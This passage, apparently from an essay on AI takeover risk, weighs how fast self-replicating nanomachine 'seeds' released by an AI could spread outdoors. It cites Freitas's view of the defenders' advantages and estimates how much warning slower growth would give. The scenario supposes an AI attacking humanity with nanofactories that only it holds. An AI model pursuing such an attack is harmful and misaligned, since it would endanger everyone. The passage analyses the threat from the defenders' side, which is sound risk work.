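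Outdoor seeds would be much harder to stop, because they would have no power supply to cut off and would finish growing within 27 hours of the first visible film. Freitas argues that defenders have three advantages while replicators are still multiplying. They can stockpile defensive machines in advance, those machines need not spend effort copying themselves, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. However, he assumes that both sides have equally good technology. If only the AI had nanofactories, the defenders would have no such machines, and even a correct alarm might come too late.

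Slower growth would allow more warning. If each doubling took a week, there would be one machine per 4,000 soil bacteria ten weeks before the build-up finished, and the machines would cover 1 percent of the ground five weeks before. Scientists would have time to capture some, find out how they worked and look for a weakness, such as dependence on a scarce element. If a captured seed had a built-in clock, they might also learn the date of the attack.
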